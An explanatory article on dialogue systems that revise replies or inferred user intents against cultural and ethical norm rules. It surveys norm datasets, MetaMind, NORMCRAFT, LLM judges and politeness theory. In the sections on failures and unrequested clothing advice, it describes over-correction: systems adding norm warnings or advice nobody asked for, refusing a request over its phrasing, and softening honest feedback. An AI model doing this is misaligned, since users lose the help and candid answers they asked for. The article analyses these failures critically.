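# Revising dialogue systems' outputs by cultural and ethical rules, and how such revision fails

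## What does it mean to revise a dialogue system's output against norms?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of writing. Some of these systems revise their replies before sending them, which means they compare a draft with written rules of conduct and change it where the two conflict.

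The rules come from norms, which are expectations about behaviour that a group shares and upholds through approval, disapproval or law. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Compass* that people also use the word "norm" for what a group does on average. This can differ from what the group approves of, as when most people in an office gossip but disapprove of gossip. Here, a rule is a norm written as text that a system can apply, ideally with the conditions under which it holds. No list of rules will be complete. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, describe norms as vast in number, quick to change, often arbitrary and frequently only partly put into words.

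Suppose an employee tells an AI assistant at work, "I can't stop thinking about how she ran that meeting." The employee may be attracted to the colleague, admire her skill, or still be annoyed that she let nobody else speak. To answer, the system has to guess what the speaker wants, believes or feels beyond the literal words. This guess is called the inferred intent. Suppose the system first guesses romantic interest, but also has the rule "Romantic suggestions are not appropriate in professional settings", an example from *MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Because the guess conflicts with the rule, the system replaces it with professional admiration and asks what the colleague did so well. The rule is a role expectation, a norm that depends on who the speakers are to each other, so the same guess would raise no conflict between two friends at dinner.

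In that case the system changed its inference about what the employee intended, which is called reinterpretation. It could also have kept its original inference and changed its reply from "Why not ask her to dinner?" to "What was it about the way she ran it?" Or, if the employee wanted to send the colleague the message "I can't stop thinking about how you ran that meeting", the system might propose "I learned a lot from how you ran that meeting" instead. Changing the wording of a reply or a message is called rewriting. Rewriting or advice meant to repair an utterance that broke a norm is usually called remediation.

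It matters a good deal whether the system changes an inferred intent, a reply, or a message. An inferred intent is a claim about someone's mind. Office rules don't affect whether it is true, and the employee normally never sees it. A reply is the system's own speech, while a message goes out under the employee's name to a reader who doesn't know that another version existed.

### From draft to revision

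In most designs, the system drafts a response, finds the rules that apply to the situation, checks whether the draft conflicts with any of them, revises it if so, and reviews the result.

Cheng and colleagues use one language model to pick out the norms relevant to a user's request from a larger list, which the researchers can first narrow by country. A second model then decides whether the response violates any of those norms. Because their purpose is to test models, they do not revise the response. In Wynn and colleagues' method, an agent submits its proposed output to a separate "normative module", which edits the output to fit a community's norm and may run on a more powerful model.

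The module has to infer the norm from transcripts. The researchers chose deliberately silly norms, such as writing "brimble" for "because", so that no model could know them from training. One version of the module edits straight from the examples, while another first puts the norm into words and then edits. In both cases, a mistake in inferring the norm can carry over into the edits. When the community had idle habits alongside the one norm it enforced, the modules copied the habits too. One module wrote itself a rule requiring the words "side" and "velmish", which no member of the community was enforcing, so an edit could follow that rule perfectly and still be wrong.

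Revision is easily confused with other ways of keeping a system within bounds, such as refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This approach was brittle. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". In the workplace example, an assistant that refuses would decline to talk about the colleague at all.

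A filter classifies text but does not revise it. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a written policy and a piece of text, and output a classification with the reasoning behind it. The developer decides what to do next. Such a model could detect breaches for a revising system, but another component would have to write the revision. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform one that reasons from the written policy, so a system that relies on rules alone may detect breaches less accurately.

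Training changes the model itself. In the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, each practice answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe answer has a safety score of *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer that helps nobody gets little. Over many rounds, the reward shifts the model towards answers that are both safe and helpful, so its first draft already tends to comply. Revision produces a second version of an answer, so anyone with access to both can see what changed, whereas a trained model gives only one version. An operator can also rewrite a revision rule quickly, while changing a trained-in policy requires more training.

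### Face and politeness

Some designers name theories of social conduct in their prompts, the written instructions to a model. Zhang and colleagues name the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of "face" and the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built on it.

Goffman's *Interaction Ritual* (1967) defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. People claim this good standing by how they act, and others can grant or withdraw it. Face-work is whatever people do to keep events consistent with face. Mostly they let each other's claims stand, which Goffman calls a "working" acceptance rather than a "real" one, since it often amounts to temporary lip service.

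When something goes wrong, Goffman writes, people may tactfully overlook it or repair it in four moves: someone challenges the offence, the offender offers a correction, the others accept it, and the offender thanks them. The offender often presents the offence as a joke or as unintended. Zhang and colleagues suggest something very similar for apparent romantic intent at work, which their system may recast as a joke or a misunderstanding. But Goffman was describing a courtesy between people who may privately believe otherwise, whereas a system that records the polite explanation as what the employee meant treats it as true.

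In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson used Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, to build a model that they take to be universal. They divide face into two wants, which eLanguages' *Social interaction and face* explains for students: positive face, the want to be liked and agreed with, and negative face, the want to act without interference or imposition. Requests and criticisms threaten one or the other, and speakers choose how much to soften them. As *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the theory, this choice depends on the speakers' relative power, their social distance and the size of the request.

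Suppose the employee actually thinks the colleague let nobody else speak. A bald version is "You didn't let anyone else speak." Positive politeness affirms the listener: "You kept us moving, and I'd love to hear more voices next time." Negative politeness reduces the imposition: "I may be wrong, but would it be possible to leave a little time for questions?" An off-record version only hints at the criticism, which the colleague may well not notice: "It was a very full agenda." The employee can also say nothing. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) notes that face-saving ranges from hedging to leaving out the threatening statement altogether.

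In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and language models to give feedback on performances of varying quality. The models relied on hedging and indirectness even where people preferred warmth, and they sometimes softened their judgment of a poor performance when the stated goal was only to inform. Evaluators nonetheless preferred the models' feedback in 66% of trials.

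Naming a politeness theory in a prompt also doesn't settle whose politeness the system should follow. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes the lack of a uniform definition to a continuing tension between universal and language-specific accounts. In a test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, cited in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a standard metric rated 84.5% of a model's responses polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct.

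### Three failures

Revision can go wrong in three ways, and the workplace example can produce all of them.

| Failure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-correction | Revision without a breach, or stronger than the breach called for | The draft reply is "She clearly impressed you." The system swaps it for a reminder about conduct between colleagues. |
| Missed norm | A norm applied, but the rules lacked it, or the system did not recognise or follow it | The system fails to register that the setting is a workplace and suggests asking her to dinner. |
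| Meaning loss | A change in content, force or stance that the speaker would not accept | The employee does have feelings for her and wants advice on keeping them out of work. The system talks about chairing meetings. |

Over-correction and missed norms are errors about whether to revise. A revision that is too strong is also this kind of error, because part of it responds to no breach. If a designer makes the system more sensitive to conflicts with norms, it will miss fewer norms but over-correct more often.

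Meaning loss is an error in how the system revises, and it can happen even when the system was right to revise. In the case of the employee with real feelings, a draft that suggests dinner breaks the rule. The system could replace it with "Is it getting in the way of working with her?", which suggests nothing romantic and stays on the subject, or with "What did you learn from how she ran it?", which changes the subject. Both replacements satisfy the rule, so a check that looks only for romantic suggestions will pass either one.

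*LoSoNA* (2026), a benchmark of whether models adapt to the local norms of group conversations, instructs its grader to judge only whether a message follows the stated norm. A response that is "awkward, incomplete, terse" still counts as compliant. This is a sensible way to measure compliance, but a high score doesn't show whether the reply was useful to the person who received it.

### Who decides whether a revision worked

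The grader in such tests is usually an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another model. Researchers use judges because people cannot label tens of thousands of replies at reasonable cost. To find out whether a judge deserves trust, they compare its labels with human ones on a sample, often using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

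Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled whether model responses violated items on a rubric. The judge matched them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they matched one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 54% agreement, so both raw percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was.

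The rate at which people agree with each other also limits how closely a judge can agree with them. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, a judge can match only one of them. If they disagree on 11% of items, no judge can average more than about 94% agreement with the pair.

The ceiling on agreement between judge and human is often much lower. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human on one main label and 0.54 between two human experts. A better judge would not help much there, because the experts often disagree on the right label. By contrast, nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave ratings with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. A judge that departs far from such uniform ratings has probably made a mistake.

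How researchers phrase the question also matters. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that people in pilot studies could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently, so the researchers used a yes-or-no scale. Choosing between two acceptable revisions of one draft is the same kind of ranking task.

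High agreement can be misleading, since people may agree because they share a culture. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 judges, acknowledges that its human labels may reflect the perspectives of its North American annotators. Cheng and colleagues' judges found norm violations at rates between 4% and 23% in three models from 2025 or earlier, with lower rates for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The researchers leave validation of those judges against human experts to future work, so part of the difference between countries could come from the judges.

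Even perfect agreement among annotators would not be enough to show that a revision preserves meaning, because the test is whether the speaker would accept the change. Five annotators could all consider "professional admiration" a fair reading of the employee's sentence, and the employee could still know it was wrong.

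## How are social norms turned into rules that a model can apply?

The simplest way to write down a norm is in one sentence that judges one action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 such sentences, which they called rules of thumb. They took 104,000 one-line situations from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a set of short stories, and asked crowd workers to write one to five rules for each.

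Every rule had to contain a judgment and an action, and to make sense without the situation that prompted it. Workers also had to find the right level of generality. In one practice situation, somebody had not tipped a cashier last Tuesday. The researchers told workers that a rule about last Tuesday would be too specific and that "It's rude to be cheap" would be too vague. Their model answer was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores," which includes a hedge ("usually") and a condition (the type of store).

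Workers then labelled the rules on 12 attributes, including legality, cultural pressure for or against the action, and the share of people who would probably agree. Workers who disagreed with a rule still recorded the judgment it expressed, but showed their disagreement by estimating that few people would agree. The dataset can therefore include unpopular rules, and a system that uses only the text of the rules lacks the estimates that mark them as unpopular.

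Several rules often apply at once. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote rules that forbid injuring people, forbid stealing, condemn betraying a friend and permit wanting revenge. The dataset does not rank these rules, so a system's judgment would depend on which one it retrieved.

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, applied the same format to chatbots. They put questions from a Reddit forum to three chatbots of the time, and three workers each wrote a rule about each reply. This gave 99,000 distinct rules for 38,000 exchanges. Each worker also rated two things:

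- **Consensus:** the share of people worldwide who would agree with the rule, on five levels from under 1% to over 99%.
- **Severity:** how serious it is to break the rule, from 1 ("fine") to 5 ("worst").

Finally, the worker wrote a revised answer that either followed the rule or stayed neutral, so the corpus contains actual revisions. In one example, a chatbot had said it was acceptable to discipline a stranger's child. The worker wrote that strangers have no authority to do this, estimated that about half of all people would agree, and rated the severity 3. The revised answer takes the opposite view from the chatbot's, although a neutral answer would have fitted the worker's estimate of agreement better.

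The ratings are unreliable. Human ratings correlated with the corpus's reference ratings at only 0.30 for severity and 0.17 for consensus, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The workers all lived in the United States and only a quarter leaned conservative, so the "global consensus" rating is a fairly narrow group of Americans' guess about what the world thinks. A system that used the severity score to decide how strongly to revise a reply would be relying on a number that people reproduce poorly.

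Human evaluators found the rules written by the best models of 2022 about as relevant, on average, as those written by people. But the strongest of these models still produced an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time, so a model that can produce many plausible norms may still pick one that has nothing to do with the conversation.

### Adding conditions

In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to write down when a norm applies. They again borrowed from Goffman, using his comparison of social life to theatre, in which people play roles in a setting. Each of the 155,000 norms links a behaviour to a setting and a set of conditions, such as a person's role, age or current activity, the time of day, or the country.

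NormBank reversed the usual procedure. Forbes and colleagues gave workers a situation and asked for rules, whereas NormBank's workers were given a behaviour and a setting and asked under what conditions the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For example, drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but not of the barista on duty.

This design makes the norms non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can cancel a conclusion that held before. It is normally fine for a waiter to drink soda, and normally fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while serving. A system therefore can't work out the rule for a new situation just by combining the rules for simpler ones. Similarly, the office rule about romantic suggestions covers two colleagues, but a suggestion of dinner is harmless if they are married to each other.

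In NormBank, the label "unexpected" covers both forbidden and merely rare behaviour, and "expected" covers both duties and habits. A system that corrected everything labelled "unexpected" would therefore also correct behaviour that is only unusual. Ziems and colleagues intended the labels to describe social life and ask users not to treat them as advice.

The added detail also gave workers more to get wrong, or at least to disagree about. When other people checked a sample of the human-written situations, they judged only 55% to be correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge among the workers, who also all lived in the United States. One annotator, probably familiar with a Cambodian New Year tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for that day, while another marked it as unexpected.

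### Norms between people and norms for an AI

Unlike these formats, *Cultural Compass* records whether a norm applies to the AI itself. This is one of six dimensions by which Cheng and colleagues classify norms. One of their examples is a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited.

The norm's *cultural context* is Canada. Its *situational context* is specific because it concerns personal conversations, whereas a general norm applies everywhere. Its *interactional context* includes conversations between people and conversations between a person and an AI. Its *domain of conduct* is language, while other norms govern behaviour or belief. Its *mode of articulation* is both descriptive and prescriptive, because the sentence is both a report of a practice and an instruction to follow it. Its *basis of adherence* is informal, because people learn the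 norm from each other and no law enforces it.

The interactional context has the most direct bearing on revision. An Egyptian norm from the same source, that guests should leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host, applies only between people. A model can still go wrong by advising a guest to clear the plate. With the Canadian norm, the model can break the norm itself by asking unprompted about the user's relationships.

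So a system needs two separate checks, one for whether the reply encourages the user to break a norm among people and one for whether the reply itself breaks a norm for how an AI should address a person. In a Canadian office, "Why not ask her to dinner?" could fail both. A reply that points out the user's own breach passes the first check but might fail the second if it is rude.

Designers also cannot simply apply norms between people to an AI. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may expect more deference from an AI than from another person, and care less about reciprocity. Existing datasets contain mostly norms between people, so they offer the least material on the norms for AI that a system needs when it revises the manner of its replies.

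To test models, Cheng and colleagues took norms from NormAd, a dataset of etiquette from many countries, and generated 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts combine four kinds of request (such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation), five scenarios, and two versions, one naming the country and one not. Two scenarios test norms among people, two test norms for the AI, and the norm is irrelevant in the fifth. The table gives the share of violations that an LLM judge found.

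| Model | Norms among people, country not named | Norms among people, country named | Norms for the AI, country not named | Norms for the AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country helped Gemini with norms among people, but it made no difference to GPT-4o on those norms, and Claude's rate went up. Each prompt was run only once, so the small differences may be noise. The models are also old now.

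The larger uncertainty is still that no experts checked the two judges. If the judge that selects relevant norms chose one that didn't apply, the other could report a violation that nobody in the country would recognise. The table demonstrates the method reasonably well, but it doesn't establish how often these models would offend anyone.

### One model writes the norms, another answers

NormBank and NormAd are stored lists. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write the norms that fit a particular question. This "norm generator" produces up to three short statements. A second model, the "responder", then receives the question and the statements and writes the answer. The responder is frozen, meaning its parameters never change, so one generator can work with many responders.

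Before the first draft, NORMCRAFT supplies a short list of norms that fit the case. It does not revise the draft afterwards, but a system that does needs the same kind of list and could check the draft against it.

The training data started from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. Another model turned them into scenes of three types, which the researchers call views. Take the norm that visitors in Israel remove their shoes before entering a home:

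- **Prospective:** a visitor sees a pile of shoes by the door and hesitates. Nobody has acted yet.
- **Adherence:** the visitor has taken off their shoes.
- **Violation:** the visitor has walked in with their shoes on.

The generator has to recover the same norm from all three. If it were trained only on scenes where people follow norms, it might learn to describe whatever happens in a scene as the local custom. For most violation scenes, it also learns to state which part of the behaviour conflicts with the norm and, if the source gives one, the reason for the norm. It must not judge the person or answer the question.

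#### Measuring the answers

Zhang and colleagues score the final answers against a reference norm for each question. An LLM judge lists the claims about norms in a response and marks those that match the reference. Let *n* be the number of claims in a response, *m* the number that match, and *N* the number of responses:

Coverage = (number of responses with *m* > 0) / *N*

Faithfulness = (sum of *m* / max(*n*, 1) over all responses) / *N*

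Suppose someone asks how to behave at dinner with a family in Cairo, and the reference norm is to leave a little food. One response recommends leaving some food, bringing sweets, greeting the oldest person first and taking off one's shoes. Only one of its four claims matches the reference, so its Coverage is 1 and its Faithfulness is 1/4. A second response mentions only the food and scores 1 on both measures, while a third gives no norms and scores 0 on both. Averaged over the three responses, Coverage is 67% and Faithfulness is 42%.

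A response gets full Coverage for a single match, even if it misses other norms that matter. Faithfulness falls when a response adds a norm that is true but absent from the reference, so the advice to bring sweets would lower the score even if it were excellent.

#### What the tests found

The main test used 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, all based on cultural norms. The researchers also used CultureBank, which pairs questions with descriptions of customs gathered from TikTok and Reddit. All figures below are percentages, and the responder is always the same small model.

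| Method | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Responder with stored norms found by keyword search | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Responder trained on example answers | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| Generator without norm training, shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
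| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On SafeWorld, NORMCRAFT raised Coverage by 24.4 percentage points and Faithfulness by 21.5 over the responder alone. On CultureBank, it barely changed Coverage, and its Faithfulness of 28.1% was below the 34.9% of a responder trained directly on example answers. Even at 34.9%, about two-thirds of the claims in an average response had no match in the reference.

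The keyword search gave the responder norms from the generator's training data, and the results were worse than with no norms. A stored norm can share many words with a question and still concern another country or occasion.

Zhang and colleagues also had two people score 200 of the SafeWorld responses without knowing which system had written them. NORMCRAFT again did clearly better than the responder alone, with 73.0% Coverage against 51.0%. But the generator without norm training, shown just three examples, scored slightly higher than NORMCRAFT on both Coverage (75.0% against 73.0%) and Faithfulness (47.6% against 45.8%). The sample covered only 50 questions, and the uncertainty around these two small differences easily includes zero.

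The human check supports the two-step design but doesn't show whether the special training adds anything. Writing out the norms before answering seems to help a small model a great deal, but the benefit shrinks as the responding model gets larger. Within one family of models, the gain in Coverage fell from 36.4 points for the smallest to 13.5 for the largest.

#### How errors pass from one model to the other

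Zhang and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly broad norm can carry over into the answer. The generator gives no estimate of its confidence, and the system has no procedure for norms that conflict. The responder is instructed that the norms may be incomplete or wrong and that it should use them only when relevant. It therefore has to filter them itself, although it is often the weaker of the two models and was given the norms because it needed help.

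In 521 of the 1,290 training examples, the instruction specified a single statement, but the target answer contained two or three. A generator trained on these examples may learn to write more norms than requested.

For 291 of the 483 SafeWorld questions in the main test, the generator is told that the described conduct violates a norm and has to identify which one. The instructions for another 116 questions also refer to "violated" norms. Good results on these questions don't show that the generator would output nothing when no norm had been broken, which a revising system needs as much as the ability to identify violations.

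Another option is to train the norms into the answering model, so that no written statement passes between two models. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) placed 1,636 norms in scenes without stating them, and trained a reward model to score how well an answer fits the culture. One small model's average rating on the paper's own test rose from 3.27 to 3.69 out of 5 after it was trained against these scores. The automatic evaluator that gave the test ratings also produced the reward model's training scores, which may inflate the result. The trained model doesn't list norms before it answers, so a user who receives strange advice has no rule to inspect or dispute.

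### Unrequested clothing advice

The first example in the NORMCRAFT paper is a request for advice about sunscreen. When the prompt includes the generated norms, the responder also recommends culturally appropriate clothing. The researchers present this as an improvement.

There is a case for mentioning local dress norms in an answer about sun protection. Clothing protects against the sun, so a good answer would cover it anyway, and a traveller may not know enough about local expectations to ask. If the user had mentioned walking from the beach to a place of worship in a swimsuit, an answer that discussed only sunscreen would have left out a relevant norm.

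Without such a detail, though, the addition looks more like over-correction. Recommending sunscreen alone breaks no norm about dress. The user may have lived in the country all their life, or may already dress as local people expect. They may also take the addition as a comment on their body or morals, when they only asked about protecting their skin. A sensible reply would mention clothing as sun protection, and bring up the cultural expectation only if it is relevant to the user's plans.

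However, a complete and accurate answer about sunscreen scores zero on both measures, Coverage and Faithfulness, if it mentions no norms. Tuning a system to raise these scores would therefore reward it for bringing up norms, whether or not the user had any use for them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications let users explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it. Their experiments tested single answers, so they don't show how well this would work.

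### What a single sentence leaves out

NORMCRAFT has 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, an average of about five each. So few statements can't represent a country, and most countries contain several cultures. Cheng and colleagues use the country as a practical stand-in for culture and say that the right unit may be larger, such as "Western culture", or smaller, such as a subculture. NormBank also uses the country this way.

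Using a country as a stand-in for a culture hides differences between regions, religions, generations and families. Forbes and colleagues found that even among American crowd workers, estimates of how many people would agree with a rule varied somewhat with the worker's gender, education and whether they lived in a city. A guest who followed the rule for Egypt by leaving some food would surprise an Egyptian host who hates waste.

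NORMCRAFT guards against the crudest version of this mistake by instructing the generator not to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from a name or language, and to treat a location as information about the setting, not about what everyone there believes. But the statements it learns from are often like "In Israel, removing shoes before entering someone's home is considered respectful", with no indication of who considers it respectful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such guidance can reinforce stereotypes or turn a common practice into an obligation. They add that some recognised practices perpetuate discrimination, and a system that simply enforced the local norm would not be neutral in those cases.

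Reducing a norm to one sentence loses even more when people disagree about the norm. In an example from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a chatbot answers a question about illegal marijuana use by saying that it smokes to relax and that this helps its anxiety. Of the four rules that apply, two count against the reply, because they oppose using harmful substances and breaking the law, and two support it, because they favour trying recreational drugs and using any treatment that works. A system given only one of these rules will find either a clear breach or no problem. Either result reflects one side of a public dispute without showing that the dispute exists.

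Lists of rules often support only one side of a moral judgment. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that most of the Social Chemistry situations it used had rules for only one side. The researchers created rules for the other side by replacing words of judgment with their opposites, for example turning "It is okay" into a disapproval of the same action. The new rules state the opposing judgment but lack the reasons or exceptions that its supporters would offer.

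A better rule would record the disagreement. For the office, it might read: "Many employees would find it intrusive if an assistant suggested romance with a colleague, but some would welcome advice about a relationship they have raised themselves." A system with this rule has a reason to ask the employee what they meant before changing anything. But such rules are longer, and Ziems and colleagues found with NormBank that sets of conditions can become too unwieldy for people to write or for a model to take in. NORMCRAFT allows three statements per question, and a norm with two sides and one exception would use all of them.

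## How does a system reinterpret what a user meant?

MetaMind, the source of the rule about romantic suggestions at work, revises its guess about what a user meant before it writes a reply. Zhang and colleagues presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The system has three agents, each a language model with its own prompt and task:

1. The Theory-of-Mind Agent proposes hypotheses about the user's mental state. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others.
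2. The Moral Agent revises the hypotheses under a set of rules and selects one. Another version of the paper calls it the Domain Agent.
3. The Response Agent writes a reply based on the selected hypothesis and then checks it.

The Theory-of-Mind Agent starts with three to five commonsense interpretations of what the user left unsaid. It compares them with a "social memory", which stores the user's preferences and emotional habits, and labels each mental state as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought. It then adds hypotheses of different types to avoid repeating one idea in different words. For the employee who can't stop thinking about how a colleague ran a meeting, the list might include attraction, resentment and a wish to run meetings the same way.

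In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the AI, which is playing a friend, that they would love more energy but have no time to exercise in the mornings. The Theory-of-Mind Agent proposes that the user doubts their own discipline, wants an easy way to get started, or feels overwhelmed by their schedule. The Moral Agent works under three constraints: offer something that takes ten minutes or less, emphasise the immediate benefits, and don't apply pressure. It outputs a single hypothesis, that the user thinks exercise means long sessions that won't fit into a morning. The Response Agent suggests a ten-minute jog.

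The reply is sensible, but the example departs from the formal description, in which the Moral Agent writes one revised version of each hypothesis. Here three hypotheses became one that isn't a rewording of any of them. The constraints are also instructions for a reply, unlike the rule about romance, which concerns which interpretations are acceptable. Commenting on such examples, Zhang and colleagues describe the Moral Agent as creating the constraints itself, so an operator couldn't review a fixed list of them in advance.

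### The revision prompt

The Moral Agent's prompt contains one hypothesis, a type of rule and the relevant rules. The agent first flags any parts of the hypothesis that violate a norm, along with any ambiguous social signals. It then reinterprets the hypothesis with a method that depends on the type of rule.

| Type of rule | Method in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Cultural | "Remap" the interpretation using Hofstede's dimensions of national culture |
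| Ethical | Apply the principles of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE |
| Role-based | "Enforce" Goffman's theory of facework |

Each method takes up one line. The prompt doesn't explain the theories, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned about them in training.

The ethical and role-based methods are poorly suited to working out what a user meant. Principles for designing systems can help decide what a reply should do, such as protect someone's privacy, but they don't help determine whether the user is angry. Facework is also a poor guide to intent, since people can be courteous without believing what they say.

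Next, the agent adjusts the tone of the hypothesis on a scale from 1 (informal) to 5 (formal), using Brown and Levinson's politeness markers. The user doesn't normally see the hypothesis, so it doesn't need to be polite the way a reply might, and softening it can change its content. For example, "The employee is furious with her" might become "The employee has some concerns about her approach", and the Response Agent would then reply as if the employee were much calmer.

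Finally, the agent outputs the original hypothesis, the revised one and a log of changes. The log lists the parts the rules affected, the techniques used and any remaining risks. A developer could use it to find bad revisions. However, the prompt includes no instruction to leave a hypothesis alone if it breaks no rule.

### Hofstede's dimensions and the individual user

The social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised his dimensions to compare countries. One contrasts individualism, which emphasises personal goals, with collectivism, which emphasises the group. In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He first tried to analyse the answers across individuals, but found that they made much more sense when he compared country averages.

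The main objection to judging individuals by these dimensions is that it commits the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about members of a group from data about the group. McSweeney (2013) gives the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because most or all of its members are very decisive. Hofstede himself held that his scores can't be applied to individuals without committing this fallacy, according to *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*.

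People within a country differ, and Brewer and Venaik (2014) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* that scales which correlate across countries also do not correlate in the same way across individuals. Suppose that countries where more adults live with their parents also have more people who put loyalty to the group first. Within each country, the adults who live with their parents may do so because rents are high, and may be no more loyal than anyone else. The two answers would then form a meaningful scale for countries but not for individuals. Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, conclude that nobody should use the national scores to infer an individual's behaviour or preferences.

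MetaMind's prompt calls for this kind of inference. Suppose the employee works in Seoul and is annoyed that the colleague let nobody else speak. A model that associates South Korea with collectivism might "remap" the annoyance as worry about team harmony, although the employee expressed no such worry.

Models may tend to do this anyway. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a study of the emotions that language models attribute to people of different nationalities, found that many responses repeated Hofstede's contrast between individualist and collectivist societies. Llama-3.2 associated China with harmony, India with family obligations and the United States with individual concerns. An instruction to use Hofstede's framework would probably strengthen this tendency.

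Data about individuals would be a better basis. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* calculates scores on two revised dimensions for 44,000 people from 54 countries, on the grounds that "people communicate, not countries". Such scores could show how widely people in one country vary and might suggest a reading the system had overlooked, but they wouldn't show what this employee meant.

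### Choosing between the revised hypotheses

After the revisions, the Moral Agent scores each revised hypothesis *h* and passes the highest-scoring one to the Response Agent:

score(*h*) = λ · *P*(*h* | context) + (1 − λ) · log [*P*(*h* | context) / *P*(*h*)]

The context is the user's message, the earlier conversation and the social memory. *P*(*h* | context) is the probability of the hypothesis given the context, and *P*(*h*), the prior, is its probability without any context. The plausibility term, on the left, favours likely hypotheses, and the information-gain term, on the right, favours those that the context has made more likely. The weight λ is 0.6.

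Suppose the system is choosing between "The employee wants to run meetings as she does" and "The employee has an opinion about her". This example uses invented probabilities and the natural logarithm.

| Hypothesis | *P*(*h* given context) | Prior | Plausibility term | Information-gain term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to run meetings as she does | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.577 |
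| Has an opinion about her | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.062 | 0.482 |

The system selects the more specific reading even though it is less likely to be true. This is useful because "has an opinion about her" would fit almost any remark about a colleague and gives the Response Agent little information for its reply.

But the formula can take this preference too far. The plausibility term cannot exceed 0.6, while the information-gain term has no upper limit as the prior shrinks. For example, the hypothesis that the employee is plotting to get the colleague's job has a probability of 0.2 in context and a prior of 0.01, so its score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × log 20, or about 1.32. It scores far higher than both other readings, although the system estimates that it is 80% likely to be wrong.

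### Where the probabilities come from

MetaMind has two ways of estimating *P*. If the language model exposes its token probabilities, the system multiplies them. A token is a word or part of a word, and its probability is the model's estimate of how likely it is to come next. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this sentence after the context, not the probability that the sentence is true. Two hypotheses with the same meaning can get very different values if one uses rarer words.

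The products are also tiny. For a 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.3 per token,

*P* = 0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

The plausibility term is 0.6 times this, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The information-gain term stays large because it depends on a ratio. If each token has a probability of 0.2 without the context, the logarithm of the ratio is 20 × log(0.3/0.2), or about 8.1, and multiplying by the weight of 0.4 gives 3.2. The plausibility term is negligible in comparison, so the choice depends on information gain alone, and λ has practically no influence on which hypothesis the system chooses.

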